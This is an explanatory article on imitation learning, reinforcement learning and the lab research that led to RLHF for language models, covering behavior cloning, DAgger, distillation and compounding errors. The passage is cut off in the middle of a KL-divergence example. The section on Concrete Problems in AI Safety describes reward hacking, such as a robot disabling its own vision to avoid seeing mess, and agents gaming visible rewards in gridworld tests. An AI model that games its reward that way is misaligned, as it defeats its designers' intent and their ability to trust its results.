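# Imitation learning and reinforcement learning at the large AI labs, and what they contributed to language-model safety

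## Agents, demonstrations and rewards: the basic ideas and the labs' research

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a computer program to act. In imitation learning, the program learns from recordings of an expert doing the task, while in reinforcement learning it tries different actions and adjusts its behavior to raise its score. Between about 2013 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies used both methods to train programs to play video games and control simulated robots. Some of them also wanted to find out how a machine could learn a goal that nobody can write down. The procedure they developed later became the standard way of training language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, to follow human preferences.

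### The terms, in one game

Pong, a video game from 1972, is a simple version of table tennis. Two players each slide a racket up and down, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other's racket. The first to 21 points wins. *Policy Gradients Deep RL with Pong from Scratch*, by 8bitmp3, shows how to build a program that learns to play Pong from the pixels on the screen.

That program is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and sends back an action (up or down). The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With only two actions, one number per situation is enough to specify the policy. In *pong RL*, a worked derivation of the same exercise, the network outputs the probability *p* of moving the racket up, and the probability of moving it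 down is 1 − *p*. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at the task, here one game. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, which is +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 otherwise.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he still revises online, writes the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π as a product:

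$$P(\tau) = P(s_1) \times \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \times \pi(a_2 \mid s_2) \times P(s_3 \mid s_2, a_2) \times \cdots$$

Here $s_1$ is the state of the environment at the first step, $a_1$ is the action the agent takes there, and so on to the end of the game. The term $P(s_1)$ is the chance of starting where the game started, and $P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)$ is the chance that the environment moves to the second state after the first action. Training can change only the factors marked π. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

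$$J(\pi) = \text{average of } \left(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right)$$

where $r_1$ is the reward at the first step, the average runs over the trajectories that the policy produces, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won at once.

Imitation learning replaces the reward with demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an expert doing the task. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the learning signal as the difference between what the agent does and what the expert did. For Pong, someone would record a good player, pair each screen with the move the player made, and train the network to give that move a high probability. This method requires a skilled player but no score, and many tasks have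 neither a skilled demonstrator nor a score.

### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. This makes it a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. The trajectory is the prompt and the full response. A demonstration is a response a person has written for the model to copy.

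*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets this out formally, and two differences from a game show up in the definitions. One is that the effect of each action is known in advance. An agent playing Pong cannot be sure where the ball will go, whereas adding a token to a text yields exactly the old text plus that token. The environment's factors in the product above therefore all equal 1, and for a prompt *x* and a response *y* what remains is

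$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. Anyone with access to the model can calculate this number, and can compare it with the probability that another model gives to the same response. A good deal of later method depends on that comparison.

The other difference is that the reward usually comes once, at the end. Pong also delays its rewards, since a point comes some time after the stroke that won it, but a game to 21 gives at least 21 of them. A model that writes a 500-token answer gets one number after 500 choices, with no indication of which choices earned it. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilizing this kind of training, describes the two usual approaches. Either each token is treated as an action, or the entire response is treated as a single action that ends the episode. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning researchers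 call the single-action version a bandit problem, and that implementations usually set γ to 1, so that no token counts for less because it came later.

He adds that a Pong agent starts from random weights and plays badly at first, while a language model has already been pretrained on huge amounts of text and can do a great deal. Further training can therefore damage abilities the language model already has.

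This simple picture applies to a model that answers once and stops, but not to one that runs a program, reads the output and decides what to do next, because the model could not have known the output in advance. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training such systems, treats each round of interaction as a step and allows rewards along the way as well as at the end. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction between single-step decisions and long tasks that the model can only partly observe. Now that coding agents are a major product, a growing share of language-model training again resembles training on Pong, where the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

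### What the labs built

The London lab DeepMind showed in 2013 that an agent could learn Atari video games from scratch. Its Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimated how much reward would follow each action in the current situation and took the action with the highest estimate. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that such successes came in tasks with a single, explicit reward function. This largely explains why the labs liked games. A game comes with a score, so nobody has to design a reward, and an emulator can supply the thousands of hours of play that such an agent needs.

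Many researchers soon came to prefer policy-gradient methods, which skip the table of estimates and change the policy directly. These methods run the policy, measure how much reward each trajectory collected, and make the actions in the better trajectories more probable. OpenAI, founded at the end of 2015, put much of its early effort into this area. In 2016 it released Gym, a common interface that let one learning program attempt many tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots. In 2017 it published proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy and that later became the usual choice for language models.

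The safety work relied on these tools. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used Gym to run their games and robot tasks, and trained their agents with two existing policy-gradient algorithms. They adjusted a single setting in one of the algorithms, but their main change was to where the reward came from.

### Why safety researchers wanted agents

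In June 2016 a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a research agenda that drew many machine learning researchers into the subject. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were concerned with accidents, by which they meant harmful behavior that nobody intended and that comes from a badly chosen objective or a careless learning process. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted it grounded in real machine learning research. The paper illustrates its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

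- Avoiding negative side effects means getting the robot to clean without knocking over a vase that stands in the quickest path.
- Avoiding reward hacking means making sure that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess does not simply disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight means getting good behavior out of checks that are too costly to make often, such as asking people whether a stray object is theirs.
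- Safe exploration means letting the robot try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift means that a robot trained in offices should notice, and still behave sensibly, when it finds itself on a factory floor.

The list usefully groups the problems by their source. In the first two cases, the designer has written down the wrong objective, and learning it perfectly would only make things worse. In the oversight case, the designer can recognize the right behavior but cannot practically judge it often enough. In the remaining two, the objective is fine, and the trouble comes from how the system learned or what it learned from.

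Amodei and colleagues gave three reasons why such problems were becoming pressing, all of which concern agents. First, reinforcement learning was advancing, and it involves close interaction between a system and its environment. Some of the five problems only make sense in that setting. Second, agents and environments were growing more complex, which creates more ways for things to go wrong and for agents to game a reward. Third, systems were gaining autonomy. A speech recognizer's mistake annoys someone, but a system that runs an industrial process can do harm before anybody intervenes.

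The paper proposed experiments but reported none, and its robot was fictional. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, turned several of the problems into small test environments. Standard agents learned to maximize the reward they could see and failed wherever that reward differed from what the designers wanted. This is only a mild criticism of the algorithms, because they had no mechanism that could have made them succeed.

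### From a 2015 post to a production team

Of the five problems, scalable oversight led most directly to the training that language models now receive. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper while at Berkeley, had been thinking about how to train systems on human judgments that are expensive to collect. He says he first wrote about the idea in 2015. He has also said that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought the approach impractical simply because of its cost, and so took no interest in the deeper difficulties that worried him. A working version would at least answer that objection.

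He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He first planned to use synthetic feedback, with a program standing in for the human judge, to show that the amount of feedback needed was practical. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. The project, a collaboration with DeepMind, went better than he expected. Agents learned games and robot movements from people's choices between short video clips.

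In the middle of the same year, Christiano tried the method on language. Alec Radford, also at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype on LSTM networks, the recurrent design that transformers soon displaced. The results did not look good enough to scale up. Christiano had meant to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and later judged that timetable too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

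Geoffrey Irving also joined OpenAI in mid-2017, more convinced than Christiano that this research should be done on language models. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune them. The team built much of the infrastructure it needed while colleagues were still developing GPT-2, and finished its first project on learning from human feedback in 2019. Lambert finds the resulting paper strikingly close to current practice because it established much of the vocabulary, including reward models and the KL distance from a starting model, although its tasks were modest.

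Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. The team's follow-up paper, on summarization, improved the method until it looked ready for products. Some members began to apply it in production. Their effort, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, became a separate team and produced InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Others started on tasks where people need a model's help even to judge the answer. At the start of 2021 Christiano left OpenAI to return to theory, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over.

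### What the labs took from others

These ideas began outside the labs. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations to infer the reward function that an expert seems to be maximizing, then trains an agent on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists its weaknesses. Demonstrations are usually consistent with more than one reward function, good demonstrations may be unobtainable, the agent has trouble surpassing its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Lambert and colleagues note that papers on human feedback seldom mention this field, although the two problems are closely related.

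A second line of work had people judge the agent's own behavior. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches the agent and scores its actions as it goes. Lambert describes the result as a learned reward model, but Kaufmann and colleagues interpret the scores as estimates of an action's long-run value, which is a different quantity. TAMER worked in settings simple enough for an agent to learn a good policy quickly.

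The idea of using comparisons instead of scores came from preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups, led by Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng, introduced independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and coauthors.

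Christiano and colleagues claimed in 2017 that their advance was scale, and the claim looks fair. Their robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in Akrour's continuous tasks, and their Atari agents used no hand-made features, whereas Akrour's reward was built from them. Wilson's experiments had used simulated judges, and Akrour had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By switching to clips of one or two seconds, Christiano and colleagues could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour for less than ten times the human effort. They wrote of "preferences"; the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, caught on around 2021 and 2022, once language models had become the main use.

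### The procedure in order

Lambert reduces the early recipe for training language models to three stages: imitate written examples, fit a reward model to human preferences, and train the language model to score well on that reward model. By 2026 developers had added training on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by running a unit test or checking an answer. Several had also added a stage in which a model learns from stronger teacher models' scores on its own output. The full sequence, including the checks around it, is as follows.

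1. Copy demonstrations: people write example responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce them.
2. Correct the copy: the model makes its own attempts, and an expert or a stronger model shows what it should have done in the situations it got itself into.
3. Learn a reward from comparisons: people pick the better of two responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.
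4. Optimize against that reward: reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses that score well, while a penalty holds it near the model it started from.
5. Look for failures: researchers search for behavior that earns a high score without being what anyone wanted, and for goals that go wrong in new situations.
6. Extend the judging: where people cannot check the work unaided, other models help them find the errors.

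## Copying demonstrations

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy, by supervised learning, to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Developers still use it early in training a language model to answer questions. Its strengths and most of its faults follow from its loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

### The loss

For one recorded trajectory of *T* steps, the loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gives to the expert's actions:

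$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the observations up to step *t*, and $a_t$ is the action the expert took at that step. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum smaller, which raises the probability of the expert's actions.

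Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavior cloning applied to a pretrained language model, with written example responses as the demonstrations. For a prompt *x* and an example response *y*, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second equality holds because taking the logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum. Lowering the loss on each token therefore makes the whole example response more probable.

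These sums include only situations from the expert's trajectories, and no term in them measures the results of an action. Suppose a demonstration contains the words "a big dose of 50 mg". If the model gives "big" and "50" the same probability, both tokens add the same amount to the loss, although only a mistake in "50" could hurt a patient.

### Three systems and what reinforcement learning added

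DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go, began by learning to imitate human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. In games held back from training, it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time. The best result from any other group at the time was 44.4%. Small improvements in this accuracy led to much stronger play.

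They then gave a second network the same weights and had it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. This network won more than 80% of its games against the original network. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network did no search. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

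AlphaGo chooses its moves by searching through likely continuations, with a policy network proposing the candidates. The network trained to copy human moves did this job better than the stronger network trained with reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues write that this is presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

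Few tasks have as many recorded demonstrations as Go, which has millions of recorded games. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) studied what a small number of demonstrations could do. One person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. The team compared a network trained only to predict this player's actions, a descendant of DQN that learned only from the score, and a combined method that pretrains on the demonstrations and keeps them in memory while it learns from the score. Because a DQN estimates values rather than probabilities, the combined method's imitation loss pushes the estimated value of the player's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin.

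Four of the games show how much the outcome varied:

| Game | Player's best score | Copying alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0 | −20.4 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Breakout | 79 | 3.5 | 275.0 | 308.1 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so the copy lost nearly every point. Copying alone fell short of the player's best score in all 42 games. Hester and colleagues say it did worse than the player in every game, but by their figures it beat the player's worst attempt in seven.

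The combined method beat the best demonstration in 14 games. It also scored higher than reinforcement learning alone over the first million steps in 41 games, and reinforcement learning alone needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The demonstrations helped most where rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must make a long series of correct moves before it scores anything, and random attempts almost never produce that series. In Pong, where points come often and the demonstrator was mediocre, the agent did better without demonstrations.

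OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) tried copying on a much larger scale. People have posted enormous amounts of Minecraft play online, but the videos do not record which keys the player pressed. The researchers paid contractors to play while software logged their keys and mouse, then trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the player's action at each moment. The network could look at later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the task much easier than predicting what a player will do next. It then labeled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to play by behavior cloning on the labeled video.

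This model could chop down trees, make planks and occasionally build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 consecutive actions. It averaged 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. The team then trained agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding them for each item along the way. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward, while one that started from the model got as far as building furnaces. The best agent started from a version of the model trained further on videos of the early game. It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 12% for people given the same goal, and an iron pickaxe in over 80%, compared with 57% for people.

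Reinforcement learning made no progress in Minecraft unless it started from a model trained to copy demonstrations, but in Go it did not need one. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than its predecessor.

### How errors build up

The loss counts errors only in situations that the expert visited, but a model that makes a mistake may end up in a situation the expert never visited. Researchers noticed this early with ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a van from human driving in the late 1980s. People keep to the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain no examples of how to get back from the edge.

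How much a mistake costs depends on whether the policy recovers. Suppose that a policy errs with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps. If it recovers at once, it can expect 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad step. If it never recovers, step *t* is good only when the policy has made no mistake so far, which has probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of bad steps is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) = 100 - 99\left(1 - 0.99^{100}\right) \approx 37$$

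A test on the expert's recordings could give both policies the same score.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations the expert visits, and let *J* be the expected total cost of a policy over *T* steps, where a step costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

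One factor of *T* appears because a longer task gives the policy more chances to err, and the other because an early error can spoil every later step. In the example above, the bound comes to 100 bad steps out of 100, so it guarantees nothing. The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower error rates. If a policy errs once in 10,000 steps and never recovers, it will take about 0.5 bad steps on average in a task of 100 steps and about 2, four times as many, in a task of 200.

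Some tasks do reach this worst-case bound, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They also derive a bound that depends on how well the expert can recover from mistakes. Suppose that one wrong action, with the expert taking over afterward, adds at most *u* to the total cost. A policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself then adds at most *uT*ε over a task of *T* steps. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. To get this guarantee, a developer has to train the policy on the situations it reaches itself, as their algorithm DAgger does.

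Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument about language models in 2023. If each token goes wrong with probability *e*, an answer of *n* tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to draw a more hopeful conclusion. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* has an even chance of completing $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps without error. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step lets the model complete much longer tasks.

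Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that language models do not fit these assumptions. A model can refer back to what it has written, and its error rate sometimes falls as a text goes on. Taking the most common of several answers also improves accuracy, which would be hard to explain if errors compounded uniformly in all of them. By contrast, *LEAD* (2026) studies long puzzles and algorithms where the prompt already gives the solution method, and attributes failures to compounding mistakes in carrying out that method. Larger models make fewer mistakes per step, but size alone did not remove the compounding. The two findings are compatible because a weak sentence need not spoil the rest of an essay, while one wrong number in a chain of 200 dependent calculations carries through to the end.

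### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the expert's actions accurately for the wrong reason. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). For example, a network might be trained on video from inside a car, with a dashboard light in view that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can achieve a low loss by braking when it sees the light. In use, however, the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so the network hits a pedestrian the driver would have stopped for. The extra information makes the copy worse, because with the dashboard covered the network would have had to learn to respond to pedestrians.

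The most common misleading cue is probably the expert's previous action. People tend to keep doing what they were doing a fraction of a second ago, so a network that sees several past frames can predict the next action well just by repeating the last one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. For example, a car driven by such a network may stay still when a red light turns green, because the network has learned that stationary cars stay stationary.

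Researchers have proposed several remedies, with limited evidence for each. De Haan and his coauthors trained one policy to work under many assumptions about which features matter, then tried it in the environment to find the right assumption. They validated this only in simplified synthetic settings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues varied the starting state to identify features that do not influence the expert, and hid those features from the network. They proved that under certain assumptions their method never hides a feature that does influence the expert, but they applied it only to two small control problems, balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm.

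### Why copying does not reliably beat the demonstrator

The cloning loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the demonstrator's, including the probabilities of mistakes. Suppose that in some type of position the demonstrator makes the winning move 95% of the time and a losing move 5% of the time. A policy that copies these proportions has an average loss of 0.20. A better policy, which makes the winning move 99.9% of the time, has an average loss of 0.35, so training on this loss would make it play more like the demonstrator and lose more often.

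In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) conclude that imitation cannot take an agent far beyond human performance. They add that imitation requires people who can do the task, while people judging results only need to recognize a good one.

If many people supply demonstrations and each makes different mistakes, a policy that always takes the most probable action can play better than any one of them, though it will still repeat mistakes that most of them share. A copied policy can also contribute to superhuman play as part of a larger system, as it did in AlphaGo. But AlphaGo's search needed a way to tell who was winning, which the cloning loss does not provide.

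### When the demonstrator knows more than the model

Language models have a version of these problems that affects their honesty, which John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on PPO, described in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. Even an accurate writer of demonstrations can teach a pretrained model to make things up, because she cannot see which facts it knows. If she writes a correct answer that the model does not know, it cannot learn from that one example where the fact came from, but it can learn to give specific answers confidently whether or not it knows them. If she writes "I don't know" when the model does know the answer, she teaches it to withhold knowledge.

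Schulman saw reinforcement learning as the natural remedy. A reward can be positive for a correct answer, negative for a wrong one and zero for an admission of ignorance. If the reward and penalty are the same size, the policy maximizes its expected reward by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The cloning loss cannot express this rule, because it measures only how closely the model's words match the writer's, not whether they are true.

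Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first checked which facts a model could already recall, then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer sets with different proportions of new facts. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the ones it could already recall. As it learned them, it made more errors on other questions it had previously been able to answer. Katie Kang and colleagues found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned to respond to such questions by saying it didn't know the answer gave the same response to other unfamiliar questions.

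These tests support Schulman's mechanism, but it is not the only source of fabrication. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argue that pretraining itself leads to some false statements, because a model cannot infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns in the text. They also blame benchmarks that give points for lucky guesses and none for saying "I don't know".

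Pedro Ortega and others at DeepMind had analyzed a related failure in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). For example, a doctor might write example answers while looking at a patient's test results, which the recorded prompts leave out. An answer might say that an infection is bacterial and then recommend an antibiotic. A model trained on her answers can't see the results, so it names each cause about as often as she did. Once the model writes "bacterial", that word becomes part of the text it is continuing. In the training data the word was always based on a laboratory test, so the model continues as if a test had confirmed it. The paper uses the term "delusion" for this failure, in which an agent mistakes its own action for evidence about the task.

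The failure occurs only when something the model cannot see influenced the demonstrator. Ortega and his coauthors think that many practical tasks are not seriously affected. For tasks that are, they argue that the model should learn about the task only from the effects of its actions, never from the fact that it chose them. Training such a model requires an expert to show what she would have done in the situations the model reached.

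### Tests on recent language models

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment in 2025 that isolates the effect of a model's own mistakes. The prompt listed five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right, but even the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error when it answered without reasoning first.

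The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. Larger models kept up the task for more turns but were no less sensitive to the planted errors. The proposed explanation is that models copy the pattern of mistakes, because most of their training consists of predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

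"Thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. These models have usually had a lot of reinforcement learning, so the result is consistent with the idea that the weakness comes from imitation. But the extra reasoning also lets a model recompute the total, which could explain the result instead. The experiment provides little evidence about hidden knowledge, because the model had all the information it needed. It does confirm the broader claim that a model can treat its own earlier output as a guide to what should come next.

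*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on a different kind of task, predicting how a situation described in text will change over many steps. The experimenters planted an invented fact in the model's description of the situation. The fact continued to affect the results when the model based each prediction on its previous one, but the effect faded when the model reasoned through the steps without feeding its predictions back in. Among models trained with the same data and method, the version that did not reuse its predictions was also more accurate over long stretches.

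### Choosing demonstrations and checking the copy

A model trained to copy demonstrations may need a huge number of them if it has to do the job unaided, but a few may be enough if it is only a starting point for learning from rewards. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of play, and stone tools only when trained on the full 70,000 hours and then fine-tuned. Ibarz and colleagues, who combined demonstrations with learning from rewards, improved their Atari agents significantly with a fifth of their demonstrations, typically a single game, and half the demonstrations worked about as well as the full set.

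Who gives the demonstrations can matter more than how many people give them. Fine-tuning the Minecraft imitation model on early-game videos from the internet made it build 2.5 times as many crafting tables, while fine-tuning it on contractors who had ten minutes to build a house made it build 213 times as many. Yet in preliminary trials the internet videos gave the better starting point for reinforcement learning, so the model that plays best after imitation alone is not necessarily the best one to train further. Weak demonstrators can do harm. In the racing game Enduro, where the human player was poor, demonstrations lowered the final scores of Ibarz's agents. By Schulman's argument, developers of a language model should also find out what it knows before they write its examples, and should show it admitting ignorance about the rest.

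A low loss is weak evidence that imitation has worked. Pfrommer and colleagues describe the typical symptom of causal confusion as a low loss on the recordings and poor performance in use. A rising loss does not always mean worse performance, either. The Minecraft imitation model's loss on contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the training data, but its play did not get worse, and its performance after fine-tuning kept improving.

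Developers therefore have to test the copy by running it, preferably in situations where a real skill and a superficial imitation would lead to different behavior. They can start a driving policy at the edge of the lane, or cover the dashboard light and see whether the policy still brakes for a visible pedestrian. With a language model, they can plant a mistake early in its work and see whether it notices, or ask for the birthday of a person who does not exist. A model that supplies a date has learned the form of an answer but not when to give one.

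## Correcting a model on its own output

To teach a policy to recover from its mistakes, researchers can let it run and then ask the expert it imitates what to do in the situations it reached. Ross and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University turned this idea into DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". AI companies later adapted it to language models, with a stronger model as the expert.

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to copy the recordings.
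2. Run that policy and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those situations.
4. Add these pairs of situation and action to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, then go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the simplest form of the method, the policy chooses every action after the first round, and the expert only labels the situations that result. In other versions, the expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, because the first policies make mistakes that lead to situations later policies will never reach.

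In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, plain cloning did not improve with more recorded laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. DAgger's policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy often got stuck against one. DAgger's policy got stuck there too, but the expert labeled those situations, and the policy learned to get free.

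Ross and colleagues also tried a task closer to language, in which a model read a handwritten word one letter at a time and used each guess to help predict the next letter. A model that was always given the correct previous letter during training got 83.6% of letters right, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%.

### Why the errors stop multiplying

To derive the *uT*ε bound on the extra cost of a policy trained on its own situations, Ross and colleagues imagine a series of runs in which the copy acts for the first *t* steps and the expert finishes the task. Writing $J_t$ for the expected cost of such a run,

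$$J(\text{copy}) - J(\text{expert}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(J_t - J_{t-1}\right) \le uT\varepsilon$$

Two neighboring runs differ only in whether the copy or the expert acts at step *t*. The copy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the steps, and each disagreement adds at most *u* to the total loss. Summing these differences over all *T* steps gives the bound.

The benefit depends on how easily the model can recover from a mistake. When a kart falls, the game puts it back in the middle of the track, so *u* is small. If one mistake can spoil everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of the length. A coding agent can undo a bad edit, but it may have no way to restore a file after deleting the only copy.

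DAgger also has to achieve a low ε, which is hard because every new policy reaches new situations. Ross and colleagues proved that, over enough rounds, the policies' average loss approaches that of the single policy that best fits all the collected data. At least one of the policies must then do about that well in the situations it reaches itself. Their proof requires a strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Their linear controllers had such a loss, but neural networks do not, so the guarantee does not apply directly to language models.

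### A teacher for every token

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Developers usually did this on a fixed set of texts, which creates the same mismatch as cloning, because the student learns to continue good text and then has to continue its own. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, working mainly at Google DeepMind, introduced a method called generalized knowledge distillation. They treated distillation as an imitation problem with an expert that can be queried, an idea they credited to DAgger.

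The student writes a response to a prompt, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that response. Training then reduces the average gap between the two models:

$$L(\theta) = \text{average over the student's responses } y \text{ of } \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, whereas DAgger's expert names one action. The method can also mix in responses from a fixed dataset. The student needs some initial competence, so Agarwal and colleagues started with models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

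The experiments used Google's T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as ordinary distillation methods did in summarization, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. With 5% of the news articles and no human summaries, on-policy training produced a better small summarizer than ordinary distillation did with all the articles and their summaries.

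### Forward and reverse KL

The usual choices for *D* are two versions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that the teacher gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The two divergences are

$$\text{forward} = \sum_a \pi_T(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_T(a)}$$

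where *a* runs over the two answers. They rank the following two students in opposite order:

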